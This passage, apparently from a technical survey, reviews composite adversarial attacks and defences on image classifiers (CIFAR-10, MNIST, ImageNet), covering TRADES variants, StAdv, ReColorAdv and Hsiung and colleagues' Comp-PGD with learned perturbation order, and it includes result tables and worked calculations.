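Rowe and colleagues trained networks with TRADES, changing only the set S(x) that the altered images come from. For RT, they drew ten random transformations of each training image and kept the worst, following Engstrom and colleagues. For the union, they used Tramèr and Boneh's "max" strategy, and for the composition, they ran PGD on the worst of the ten. A fifth method, called TRADES-All, mixes noise, RT and composite examples. The noise-trained model in the table is the one Zhang and colleagues published with TRADES.

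The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, with Adaptive AutoAttack as the noise attack. The TRADES weight β is 6 except in the last column.

| Trained on | Clean | RT | Noise | Union | Composition | Composition, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 84.9 | 18.5 | 53.0 | 10.6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| RT | 94.9 | 82.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Union | 84.7 | 77.4 | 50.7 | 49.9 | 14.3 | 7.0 |
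| Composition | 82.8 | 68.0 | 39.8 | 38.6 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
| TRADES-All | 83.7 | 76.0 | 49.5 | 49.2 | 35.3 | 33.3 |

The union-trained model does well on the first four measures, coming within 5 points of the RT specialist under RT and within 3 points of the noise specialist under noise. But the composition causes it to misclassify about seven in ten of the images on which it withstands the union.

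Rotation and translation lower the union-trained model's accuracy by 7.3 points, and noise lowers it by 34.1. If these losses simply added up, the model would keep about 43% accuracy under composition, but it keeps only 14.3%. The same calculation predicts 25% for the composition-trained model and 42% for TRADES-All, much closer to their actual 19.4% and 35.3%. Engstrom and colleagues' additive rule of thumb therefore roughly fits the models that had composite examples in their training, but greatly overestimates the accuracy of the model trained only on the union.

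A likely reason is that the "max" strategy never adds noise to a rotated image, so the union-trained model learns to classify only clean rotated images and noisy upright ones. The RT-trained model is an extreme example of how little robustness to one perturbation type can carry over to another, with 82.0% accuracy under RT and 0% under noise.

Tramèr and Boneh's shared-budget attack lowered the accuracy of their union-trained CIFAR-10 model by only 9.7 points. The drop here is 35.6 points, but comparing the two drops doesn't isolate the effect of sharing the budget, because Rowe and colleagues use a noise budget about twice as large, along with different models and search methods. Some of the extra damage surely comes from the larger total budget.

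The model trained only on composite examples has the second-best accuracy under composition, but under noise alone it is more than 10 points less accurate than the union-trained model. Raising β from 3 to 6 should have made it more robust, but instead lowered clean accuracy by a point and accuracy under composition by 6.4 points, from 25.8% to 19.4%. The run at β = 6 may have trained badly. Rowe and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, so the results do not show how much accuracy varies between runs. The fairest comparison is probably between each method at its best β, which puts TRADES-All ahead by 9.5 points rather than 15.9.

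### Results on MNIST

On MNIST, training on the union again failed to protect against the composition. At β = 6, the union-trained model kept 91.3% accuracy under the union but 44.5% under the composition, while the noise-trained and RT-trained models kept almost none. It is much less clear that TRADES-All gives higher accuracy under composition than training on composites alone.

| Trained on | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 6 |
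|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 22.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Composition | 55.6 | 59.3 | 58.2 |
| TRADES-All | 49.5 | 58.7 | 61.7 |

The composition-trained model is ahead in two of the three settings. TRADES-All has the best single result, but it leads the best composition-trained model by only 2.5 points.

The MNIST figures also depend heavily on the choice of noise attack. When Rowe and colleagues replaced PGD with Adaptive AutoAttack, the accuracy of the union-trained model at β = 6 fell by 3.0 points on upright digits but by 25.5 points on rotated and shifted ones, from 70.0% to 44.5%. The accuracy of TRADES-All fell by 3.1 and 13.6 points. On CIFAR-10, the switch changed the accuracy of TRADES-All by roughly 5 points both with and without RT. PGD evidently misses many noisy rotated digits that a better search can find, and a better choice of rotation might find more.

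### What TRADES-All does differently

TRADES-All attacks each training image with noise, RT, or RT followed by noise, chosen with equal probability, and uses the resulting example in the ordinary TRADES loss. Rowe and colleagues designed it to avoid overspecialising on any one threat. Generalized adversarial training (GAT) trains on longer chains of perturbations.

The random choice also saves time. Only two thirds of the images need a noise attack and only two thirds need a search over RTs, whereas the union and composition methods need both for every image. On a single V100 graphics card, training on CIFAR-10 took about 30 hours with TRADES-All, 47 with composites only and 50 with the union. The standard defence, training on noise alone, took 35 hours, so TRADES-All added robustness to composites without taking longer.

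It is less clear why a model trained on composites a third of the time should withstand them better than one trained only on composites. Rowe and colleagues suggest that stability explains the difference. They applied RTs of increasing size to a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images and measured how much each classifier's scores changed from those on the original images, first without noise and then with ten steps of PGD after the RT. In both cases, the scores of TRADES-All changed least among the models with some robustness to noise. They infer that robustness to the composition requires strong stability under RT, but that too much stability may weaken a model against noise.

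The measurements fit this account but give it little support. The plots show the median image, while robust accuracy depends on the images that fail. The size of the RT is the sum of the angle in degrees and the shifts in pixels, so rotation dominates it. Score differences also depend on the scale of the scores, so a classifier whose scores lie close together will show small changes even if its predictions flip easily. A fairer measure would divide the change by the correct class's lead over the next-highest class.

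Stability under RT alone cannot explain the differences between the models either. The ordinary and RT-trained classifiers were almost perfectly stable under small RTs but had no accuracy under the composition. The union-trained model was slightly more accurate than TRADES-All under RT, at 77.4% against 76.0%, but kept less than half as much accuracy under the composition. Stability under RT and noise together tracks the results better, but it is nearly the same thing as robustness to the composition, so it can hardly explain that robustness.

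Another possibility is that easier examples help the network learn. A model that trains only on composites faces the hardest examples from the first step, while TRADES-All also gets images with just one kind of change. Kamath and colleagues found something similar when they tried to balance robustness to adversarial noise with robustness to random rotations and translations. When they trained for one and then the other, the network lost the first kind of robustness while learning the second. They did better with a curriculum that applied a random rotation and translation to every training image, then adversarial noise, and gradually made both harder. This gave a better balance than the alternatives they tried on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

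Their training images were composites, but they measured the two kinds of robustness separately and used random rather than worst-case rotations and translations. To test the idea on Rowe and colleagues' problem, one could train only on composites, starting with small angles and faint noise and raising both budgets to full size. If that model matched TRADES-All, training in order of difficulty would matter more than mixing attack types.

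## Chains of colour change, geometric change and pixel noise

Rowe and colleagues searched for a rotation first and then for noise to combine with it. An attacker who adds colour changes has more parameters to find, and can adjust them all together or one at a time. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) adjusted colour changes, small pixel displacements and noise together. Hsiung and colleagues adjusted a chain of up to six perturbations one at a time.

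### StAdv: a displacement for every pixel

The displacements come from Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. Their attack, StAdv, uses a flow field, which gives every pixel its own small displacement instead of rotating or shifting the whole image. For a pixel at position (u, v) in the new image, StAdv takes the colour at (u + Δu, v + Δv) in the original. As with rotations, the attack interpolates between neighbouring pixels, so the result changes gradually with the displacement and the attacker can compute gradients for Δu and Δv.

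StAdv minimises an adversarial loss plus τ = 0.05 times a smoothness penalty:

L_flow = Σ √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² )

The sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring pixels p and q. Moving the whole image one pixel to the left adds nothing to it, while moving neighbours in different directions adds a lot. Xiao and colleagues set no upper limit on the displacements, so the original StAdv has no budget in the usual sense. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues added a limit of 1.6 pixels for CIFAR-10, or 5% of the image width, in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019). Later attacks such as *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) also use flow fields.

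Xiao and colleagues showed 93 people an original photograph next to its StAdv version for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The participants chose the altered one 47.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected if nobody could tell the difference. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD noise, StAdv succeeded on 49.2% of images, while the two noise attacks in the same test each succeeded on fewer than 23%.

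Flow and noise are effective in different parts of an image. In a patch of clear sky, where neighbouring pixels differ by at most 2 of the 255 brightness levels, a half-pixel displacement changes a value by at most 2, but noise can change it by 8. At an edge where the brightness jumps by 100 levels, the same displacement can change a value by 50. Jordan and colleagues prove that if an image has a flat enough area and a sharp enough edge, combining flow and noise produces images that neither can produce alone.

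### ReColorAdv: one function for all colours

Laidlaw and Feizi's colour attack, ReColorAdv, applies a single function to the colour of every pixel, so pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. People are less likely to notice a uniform change to all the reds in a picture than scattered changes to single pixels, so Laidlaw and Feizi allow larger changes than they do for noise.

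To define f, they place a grid of points in the three-dimensional space of colours. The attacker chooses a new colour for each grid point, and the attack interpolates between the eight nearest points for every colour in between. There are two constraints, for grid points g, neighbouring grid points h and colour axes i:

|f(g)ᵢ − gᵢ| ≤ εᵢ

‖(f(g) − g) − (f(h) − h)‖₂ ≤ ε_smooth

The limits εᵢ cap how far any colour can move along each axis. The smoothness constraint makes similar colours move in similar ways, so that if the greens become lighter, the yellow-greens do too. Clipping enforces the caps exactly, but smoothness is harder to enforce, so Laidlaw and Feizi turn it into a penalty and minimise

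max( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i , 0 ) + λ · Σ ‖(f(g) − g) − (f(h) − h)‖₂

Here z_y is the classifier's score for the correct class, z_i is its score for class i, and λ is 0.05. The first term is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest score among the other classes, and it becomes zero once the classifier is wrong. Laidlaw and Feizi print this difference with the opposite sign, which must be a mistake, because minimising their version would help the classifier.

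Laidlaw and Feizi ran the attack in two colour spaces. Distances in red, green and blue (RGB) space match perceived differences poorly, and the RGB attack sometimes left bright green blotches. CIELUV has one axis for lightness, L, and two for colour, U and V, and its distances roughly match what people see. With each axis rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the limits on colour change are 0.1 in RGB, about 25/255, and 0.06 in CIELUV. Laidlaw and Feizi describe the CIELUV limit as 6 units of L and 3 units of U and V, but their rescaling formula gives 12 units for U and V. The CIELUV attack was also stronger, reducing an ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 3.0%, compared with 5.9% for RGB. Converting every image to greyscale before classification did not help as a defence, because changes in lightness survive the conversion.

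The smoothness penalty matters because the CIELUV grid has 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 points, far more than the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. With the caps alone, an attacker could recolour many pixels almost independently, much as noise does but with a larger budget. The penalty discourages this but does not rule it out, so ReColorAdv's perturbation set has no sharp boundary.

### Adjusting every parameter at once

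Laidlaw and Feizi took their joint method from Jordan and colleagues, who treat each perturbation as a layer, like the layers of a neural network. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Pass the image through all the layers and then through the classifier.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters of every layer.
3. Update all the parameters together, and return each layer's parameters to that layer's own budget.

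This is full-budget composition, in which every perturbation type keeps its whole budget. Both teams update the parameters with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. Jordan and colleagues ran at least 100 iterations and found that the order of the layers made little difference.

A CIFAR-10 model trained on noise of 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 81.3%. Its accuracy fell to 38.1% under noise, 58.9% under rotations of up to 7.5 degrees with shifts of up to 3.2 pixels, and 18.7% under both. The combined loss of 62.6 points is slightly less than the sum of the separate losses, 43.2 and 22.4 points, in line with Engstrom and colleagues' additive rule of thumb. StAdv was much stronger than rotation and translation, reducing accuracy to 14.0% on its own and 5.4% with noise.

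Jordan and colleagues also varied the two budgets on a model trained against flow and noise together. The table reports LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look by comparing a neural network's internal responses to them. The LPIPS values are multiplied by 1,000, and lower values mean the images look more alike.

| Noise limit (out of 255) | Flow limit (pixels) | Accuracy (%) | LPIPS |
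|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 36.1 | 2.83 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.3 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 28.2 | 2.67 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 22.8 | 2.63 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.7 | 4.13 |

Halving both budgets corresponds to an affine adversary with β = ½, and this attack was weaker than flow alone at full budget. An affine adversary could choose a different split for each image, so a shared budget allows a stronger attack than this row shows. Still, much of the drop to 9.7% probably comes from the larger total budget.

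Adding a little flow to full-strength noise lowered accuracy by 13.3 points and made the images look slightly closer to the originals. This is probably because the added flow lets the attack fool the classifier with less noise, and the attack gains nothing from further changes once the classifier is wrong. The LPIPS scores call for some caution because *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that StAdv can mislead such measures, and that adding ten steps of PGD noise made the effect transfer better between measures. The concern is minor for the table, where the attacks did not try to lower LPIPS, but more serious for another experiment by Jordan and colleagues. In that experiment, the attacker minimised LPIPS directly and reached 0.158 with flow and noise, compared with 0.231 with noise alone.

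### Every defence against every combination

Laidlaw and Feizi trained one CIFAR-10 network against each of the seven combinations of colour, flow and noise, then attacked each network with all seven. Half of each training batch was clean and half adversarial. The colour attack was ReColorAdv in CIELUV, and the noise budget was 8/255. The attacks ran for 100 iterations in training and 300 in testing. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last row is for a network trained with TRADES on noise alone.

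| Trained on | Clean | Colour | Noise | Flow | Colour + flow | Colour + noise | Flow + noise | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Colour | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Noise | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 11.7 | 8.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Flow | 82.7 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Colour + flow | 89.5 | 23.0 | 0.7 | 10.9 | 8.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
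| Colour + noise | 88.5 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Flow + noise | 82.1 | 42.7 | 35.4 | 21.9 | 13.4 | 12.2 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| All three | 88.9 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Noise, with TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 26.6 | 17.5 | 22.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |

Laidlaw and Feizi emphasise that a model trained against the triple attack kept only 3.6% accuracy under it, the lowest such figure they knew of. This is poor evidence that combining perturbation types strengthens an attack, because the same model kept only 3.5% under flow alone and 3.3% under colour and flow. The triple attack can leave its noise at zero, so an ideal search would reduce accuracy at least as much as colour and flow do.

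Training on all three perturbations hardly worked. The resulting model had 7.3% accuracy under noise, compared with 35.4% for the model trained on flow and noise. The TRADES model and the model trained on flow and noise were also slightly more robust to the triple attack than the model trained on all three.

The short search used in training is a likely cause. When Laidlaw and Feizi tested with 100 iterations, the triple-trained model kept 18.0% accuracy under noise, but with 300 it kept only 7.3%. The noise-trained model's accuracy fell only from 32.2% to 30.6%. The triple-trained model had apparently learned to withstand little more than a short search. At 100 iterations, the triple attack also left it with more accuracy (8.8%) than flow alone did (6.2%), so the joint search was weaker than one of its parts. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that combined attacks need more iterations because they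 have more parameters, and they note that adversarial training therefore requires a lot of computation.

*TaFD* offers another possible explanation, that robustness to fine noise conflicts with robustness to large-scale changes. But here the model trained on both flow and noise was more accurate under noise than the model trained on noise alone.

The TRADES row is better evidence that combining helps the attacker. Colour alone lowered this model's accuracy by 25.2 points and noise alone by 30.8, while the combination lowered it by 62.4, more than the 56.0 the two add up to. If the figures describe the same images, at least 6.4% of them fooled the model only under the combined attack. A better colour attack might have fooled the model on some of these without noise, since going from 100 to 300 iterations had already lowered accuracy under colour by 5.6 points.

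### The six links of the chain

Hsiung and colleagues build their composite attack from five semantic perturbations and L-infinity noise. With n perturbations, the attacked image is

x_adv = A_π(n)( A_π(n−1)( … A_π(1)(x) … ) )

Each A is one perturbation type with its own parameter δ, and π is their order, which can be random or learned. The formulas in the table are for pixel values between 0 and 1. "Clip" means replacing a value outside the valid range with the nearest valid one.

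| Perturbation | New value | Range of δ | Step with 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | clip(hue + δ) | −π to π | π/4 |
| Saturation | clip(saturation × δ) | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.075 |
| Brightness | clip(x + δ) | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Contrast | clip(x × δ) | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.075 |
| Rotation | Image turned by δ about its centre | −10° to 10° | 2.5° |
| Noise | clip(x + δ), with a separate δ for each value | ±8/255 (±4/255 on ImageNet) | 2/255 (1/255 on ImageNet) |

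Hue is an angle on a colour wheel, and saturation is how vivid a colour is, with 0 for grey. Rotation about a centre (c, c) relates pixel positions (i, j) and (i′, j′) as follows:

i′ − c = cos δ · (i − c) + sin δ · (j − c)

j′ − c = −sin δ · (i − c) + cos δ · (j − c)

At 10 degrees, a point 16 pixels from the centre of a CIFAR-10 image moves by about 2.8 pixels.

These budgets are generous. The brightness limit of 0.2 is 51/255, more than six times the noise limit, and the hue range covers the whole colour wheel. Laidlaw and Feizi criticised earlier hue and saturation attacks for producing green skies and purple grass, and ReColorAdv's caps are meant to prevent such results. Hsiung and colleagues require only that the label stay the same. That is reasonable for CIFAR-10, where an image of a frog keeps its label if the frog is turned blue, but it would fail in a task such as reading traffic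 lights, where colour determines the label.

### Component-wise PGD

Comp-PGD works along the chain and optimises one perturbation at a time. For perturbation k, it starts from a random value in the allowed range and repeats

δ_k ← clip( δ_k + α · sign(∇L(F(A_k(x; δ_k)), y)) )

F is the classifier, x is the image as the previous perturbation left it, and the gradient is with respect to δ_k. After T updates, the attack fixes δ_k and passes the altered image to the next perturbation. Hsiung and colleagues use T = 10 for testing and set the step size to

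α = 2.5 × (upper limit − lower limit) / 2T

For brightness, the step size is 2.5 × 0.4 / 20 = 0.05. Suppose the random start is 0.02 and the loss keeps rising with brightness. The first three updates take the value to 0.07, 0.12 and 0.17. The fourth would take it to 0.22, but clipping brings it back to 0.2. Ten steps add up to 0.5, more than the range's width of 0.4, so the search can cross the whole range from any starting point.

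Comp-PGD has two weaknesses. Because the update uses only the sign of the gradient, every step is full size. If the best brightness is 0.13, the search may jump back and forth between 0.12 and 0.17. Hue moves in steps of 45 degrees, so one run tries only a few hues. Comp-PGD is also greedy, like Rowe and colleagues' Worst-on-Worst attack, because it chooses a rotation without accounting for the effect of noise added later.

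Early stopping partly makes up for this. During testing, the attack checks the classifier's prediction after each update and returns the image as soon as the prediction is wrong. If a hue change alone fools the classifier, the attack skips the other five perturbations, so the success rate for "six perturbations" includes images that needed fewer. Without early stopping, the success rate drops by about 2 points, which Hsiung and colleagues attribute to the irregular shape of the loss. A later perturbation can undo an earlier success, and without early stopping the attack returns only the final image in the chain.

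### Comparison with grid search

A grid search over N perturbations with K values each needs K^N evaluations, or 100,000 per image for the five semantic perturbations with ten values each. Comp-PGD needs N × T × R updates, where T is the number of updates per perturbation and R is the number of random restarts, so five perturbations with ten updates and five restarts take 250. An update takes more computation than an evaluation because it also needs a gradient, but even if it takes three times as much, Comp-PGD uses less than a hundredth of the computation of the grid search.

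Hsiung and colleagues compared grid search with Comp-PGD, using all five semantic perturbations in one fixed order, and Comp-PGD had the higher success rate. They point out that grid search doesn't test the values between its grid points. For example, ten evenly spaced hues around the colour wheel are 36 degrees apart. Comp-PGD's hue steps are no finer, but each random restart tests a new set of hues.

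Engstrom and colleagues found the opposite for rotation and translation, where searching a grid of 775 points did far more damage than gradient steps. The number of parameters probably explains much of the difference. Their attack had three, but with five, 775 evaluations would allow fewer than four values of each. An attacker could combine the methods by trying a grid of angles and using gradient steps for everything else.

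### Why joint optimisation did worse here

In their *Supplementary Material*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues also report results for Ensemble-PGD, which keeps the order fixed and updates every parameter in the chain at once, much as Laidlaw and Feizi do. Ensemble-PGD was clearly weaker than Comp-PGD. The table gives attack success rates in percent for three ResNet50 models on CIFAR-10. Hsiung and colleagues trained GAT-f on composite examples in random orders.

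| Model | Perturbations and order | Ensemble-PGD | Comp-PGD | Noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All six, random | 80.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary | All six, learned | 91.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| L-infinity-trained | Five semantic, learned | 46.3 | 75.5 | – |
| L-infinity-trained | All six, learned | 72.0 | 95.8 | 38.6 |
| GAT-f | All six, random | 39.7 | 63.5 | 48.2 |

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that Ensemble-PGD does worse because it has more variables to optimise at once. Its search did fail on the ordinary model, where it missed between 8.5% and 19.3% of the images even though noise alone fools this model every time. A joint attack with all six perturbations can always use noise alone, because every semantic range includes a setting that leaves the image unchanged, such as a brightness shift of 0 or a contrast factor of 1. On GAT-f, Ensemble-PGD also did worse than noise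 alone, by 8.5 points. That comparison slightly favours noise, because *Composite-Adv*, the code published by Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, gives noise 20 updates when it acts alone and each perturbation in a chain 10.

The number of variables is a less convincing explanation. Noise on a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 variables, which Comp-PGD already updates together, and the five semantic perturbations add only five more. Without noise, Ensemble-PGD had five variables to optimise and still trailed Comp-PGD by 29.2 points on the L-infinity-trained model.

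The number and size of the updates may matter more. If Ensemble-PGD also used ten updates, as the description of the experiment suggests, it made ten in total for each pass through the chain, while Comp-PGD made ten for each of six perturbations. Each Ensemble-PGD update could also rotate the hue by 45 degrees and the image by 2.5 degrees, so the attack had to fit the noise to a different picture each time. Comp-PGD avoids this by holding the other perturbations fixed while it updates one.

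Other joint attacks have done much better with longer searches. Jordan and colleagues combined noise with rotation and translation, and noise with StAdv, and both combinations reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 model to 0.00% accuracy. Laidlaw and Feizi's triple attack did the same. The gap between 72.0% and 95.8% therefore reflects how Hsiung and colleagues ran the joint search, not a limit of joint attacks in general. *Robust Deep Learning Models Against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack* (2023) also jointly optimises noise and an attribute of the pictured subject, such as how broadly a person smiles.

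A fairer comparison would use the same number of gradient computations for both methods and allow smaller steps in the joint search. An attacker could also run Comp-PGD first, then refine all the parameters together and keep whichever of the two images is the stronger attack. This could never do worse than Comp-PGD alone, and it might correct some of the greedy choices made early in the chain.

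## Learning the order of the perturbations

Comp-PGD fixes each perturbation before it moves on to the next, so its success can depend on the order of the chain. In their composite adversarial attack (CAA), Hsiung and colleagues therefore run Comp-PGD along a chain, update the order and run it again. The order can affect both which images the chain can produce and how well Comp-PGD searches among them.

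### Which images a chain can produce

Hsiung and colleagues allow a brightness shift of up to 0.2 and a contrast factor of up to 1.3. At these limits, a pixel value of 0.5 becomes 0.91 if brightness is applied first and 0.85 if contrast is applied first. The difference of 0.06 is about 15/255, nearly twice the noise budget on CIFAR-10.

Applying brightness before contrast turns a pixel x into cx + cb, where b is the brightness shift and c is the contrast factor. Applying contrast first gives cx + b. With brightness first, the shift can add at most 0.26 when c = 1.3 and 0.14 when c = 0.7. With contrast first, the limit is 0.2 in both cases. Neither order can produce every image that the other can, so the better order depends on whether raising or lowering the contrast does more damage to the given image.

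Changing the contrast also rescales any noise added before it. A contrast factor of 1.3 increases noise of 8/255 to 10.4/255, and a factor of 0.7 reduces it to 5.6/255. Noise added after the contrast change stays at 8/255.

The other colour changes interact much less. A pixel's colour can be described by three quantities: its hue, the largest of its red, green and blue values, and the gap between the largest and smallest of those values. A hue change affects only the hue, a saturation change only the gap, and a brightness change only the largest value. Contrast scales both the largest value and the gap, so brightness and contrast are the only pair of colour changes whose order matters, as long as no value needs clipping. Swapping a rotation with a colour change alters little except the interpolated pixels and the corners, which turn grey instead of black if the image is brightened after it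 is rotated.

Clipping makes order matter more. Brightening pixels of 0.85 and 0.95 by 0.2 clips both to 1, and a contrast factor of 0.7 then reduces both to 0.7. In the other order they become 0.795 and 0.865, so the difference between them is reduced but not lost. Even so, many of the 720 possible orders give results that differ only because of clipping and interpolation.

### Noise first or noise last

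To test the effect of order, Hsiung and colleagues paired noise with each semantic perturbation on ImageNet and ran each pair in both orders. The table gives attack success rates in percent. For comparison, noise alone succeeded on 46.3% of images against the L-infinity-trained model and 57.9% against GAT-f.

| Paired with noise | L-infinity-trained, noise last | L-infinity-trained, noise first | GAT-f, noise last | GAT-f, noise first |
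|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3 | 64.6 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Saturation | 52.4 | 49.1 | 59.6 | 58.2 |
| Rotation | 60.6 | 52.5 | 60.8 | 56.5 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 50.9 | 59.7 | 57.2 |
| Contrast | 58.2 | 48.8 | 64.2 | 57.6 |

Applying the noise last gave the stronger attack in every pair, though the difference was negligible for hue against GAT-f. The gap was largest for contrast. Against the L-infinity-trained model, changing the contrast after adding the noise raised the success rate only 2.5 points above that of noise alone, while changing it before adding the noise raised the rate by 11.9 points.

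A likely reason is that noise computed last fits the image the classifier receives. If the noise is computed first, the next perturbation changes the image the noise was fitted to and may also distort the noise. Hsiung and colleagues did not test this hypothesis separately.

The brightness result suggests that fitting the noise to the other perturbation matters more than protecting it from distortion. Adding 0.2 to every pixel leaves earlier noise intact except where clipping removes it, so both orders can produce almost the same images. The attack with noise last still had a success rate 5.7 points higher, probably because it searched for the noise after the brightness was set. This would also explain why order made little difference to Jordan and colleagues' joint attack, which computes the noise gradients through every later layer.

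Contrast may have an additional effect. If an attacker lowers the contrast to 0.7 and then adds noise of 4/255, the ImageNet budget, the noise is as strong relative to the picture as 5.7/255 would be on the original. If the attacker adds the noise first, lowering the contrast weakens the noise along with the picture. To separate the two effects, one could keep the noise first but compute its gradients through the later contrast change. If the gap closed, poor fit would be the cause.

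*CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) presents a web demonstration of order effects on single images. Visitors rearrange a chain of perturbations and see how the image and an L-infinity-trained model's prediction change. They can also set each perturbation by hand with sliders, but this mode always applies noise first, which was the weaker position in the ImageNet tests.

### From an order to a blended image

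Gradient methods need quantities that can change gradually, but the order of the perturbations is discrete. Hsiung and colleagues therefore represent the order with a scheduling matrix Z, which has one row for each position in the chain and one column for each perturbation. The entry z_ij is the weight of perturbation j at position i. All entries are at least zero, and every row and column sums to 1, so Z is doubly stochastic. Z represents a definite order when each row and column contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

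With fractional weights, there is no single perturbation to apply at each position. The attack instead builds a surrogate image, which blends the results of all n perturbations at every position:

xⁱ = Σⱼ z_ij · A_j(xⁱ⁻¹; δ_j), for i = 1, …, n, starting from x⁰ = x

Each perturbation A_j uses the parameter δ_j from the latest Comp-PGD run. With six perturbations, the attack computes 36 altered images but passes only the last blend through the classifier.

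Suppose the chain has only brightness and contrast, with δ values of 0.2 and 1.3. In Z, brightness has a weight of 0.6 in first position and 0.4 in second, and contrast has 0.4 and 0.6. For a pixel of 0.5, the first blend is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.68. The second is 0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 0.884 = 0.8824, which lies between the results of the two real orders, 0.85 and 0.91.

### One update of the matrix

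The attack then computes how the classifier's loss on the surrogate image changes with each weight, adds this gradient to Z and takes exponentials:

Z ← S( exp( Z + ∂L/∂Z ) )

S is Sinkhorn normalisation. It divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeats until the row and column sums are all close to 1. Hsiung and colleagues use 20 repetitions.

For the two-perturbation example, assume that the loss simply equals the final value of the pixel. The table follows one update.

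| Stage | Brightness first | Contrast first | Brightness second | Contrast second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Z | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| Gradient | 0.826 | 0.767 | 0.880 | 0.884 |
| Exponential of their sum | 4.162 | 3.212 | 3.597 | 4.411 |
| After dividing the rows | 0.564 | 0.436 | 0.449 | 0.551 |
| After dividing the columns | 0.557 | 0.442 | 0.443 | 0.558 |
| New Z | 0.558 | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.558 |

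The gradient correctly favours applying brightness first, which gives 0.91 rather than 0.85, but the weight on that order still falls from 0.600 to 0.558 because the exponential flattens Z. With no gradient, the weight would have fallen to 0.550. With two perturbations, each update roughly halves a weight's distance from 0.5, so Z quickly loses information from earlier rounds unless the gradients are large.

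Dividing the scores by a temperature τ before taking exponentials would counteract the flattening. The Python graph-matching library pygmtools does this. With τ = 0.1, the same update would give brightness a weight of 0.91 in first position. The formula published by Hsiung and colleagues has no temperature, so the surrogate image can remain an equal mixture of many orders even when one is clearly better.

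An earlier version of the method, described in *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues, 2021), had the opposite problem. It multiplies each entry of Z by the exponential of that entry's gradient, which preserves earlier preferences. But the algorithm starts from a randomly chosen order, so Z contains only ones and zeros, and multiplication can't change a zero. Taken literally, the rule can never leave its starting order, so the code presumably did something different.

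The later formula avoids this because exponentials are always positive. Positive entries also guarantee that Sinkhorn normalisation converges. *End-to-end permutation learning with Hungarian algorithm* shows 3 × 3 matrices of zeros and ones on which the row and column steps oscillate instead of converging.

### Reading an order from the matrix

After the update, the attack has to turn the weights back into a definite order. Hsiung and colleagues write that they use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one assignment with the largest total weight. But the formula they print simply takes the largest entry in each row:

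π(j) = arg max z_j

Here z_j is row j of Z. With two perturbations the methods agree, apart from ties. With three or more, the largest entries of two rows can be in the same column, as in this doubly stochastic matrix:

| Position | Hue | Contrast | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The row-wise rule gives hue, hue and noise, leaving out contrast. The Hungarian algorithm gives hue, contrast and noise, with a total weight of 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.3, the highest of the six possible orders.

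The difference could affect the results as well as the notation. If the row-wise rule put noise in two positions and the attack gave each its own budget, the total change could reach 16/255 instead of 8/255. Two rotations could turn the image by 20 degrees. The attack would then exceed its stated limits and omit another perturbation.

Tsai and colleagues give only the row-wise rule. *Composite adversarial attack model training for neural networks* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a US patent on the method held by IBM and National Tsing Hua University, claims a "Hungarian assignment process" after Sinkhorn normalisation. The guide to Hsiung and colleagues' code lists random, scheduled and fixed orders but does not explain the assignment step. The Hungarian algorithm is probably the intended method, since it always gives a valid order, but these documents do not show which rule produced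 the published results.

### What the blend leaves out

The surrogate image can be a poor guide to real chains because it includes chains that the attacker cannot use. In the example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, multiplying out the two blends gives four chains:

- Brightness then contrast has a weight of 0.36 and gives 0.91.
- Contrast then brightness has a weight of 0.16 and gives 0.85.
- Brightness twice has a weight of 0.24 and gives 0.90.
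- Contrast twice has a weight of 0.24 and gives 0.845.

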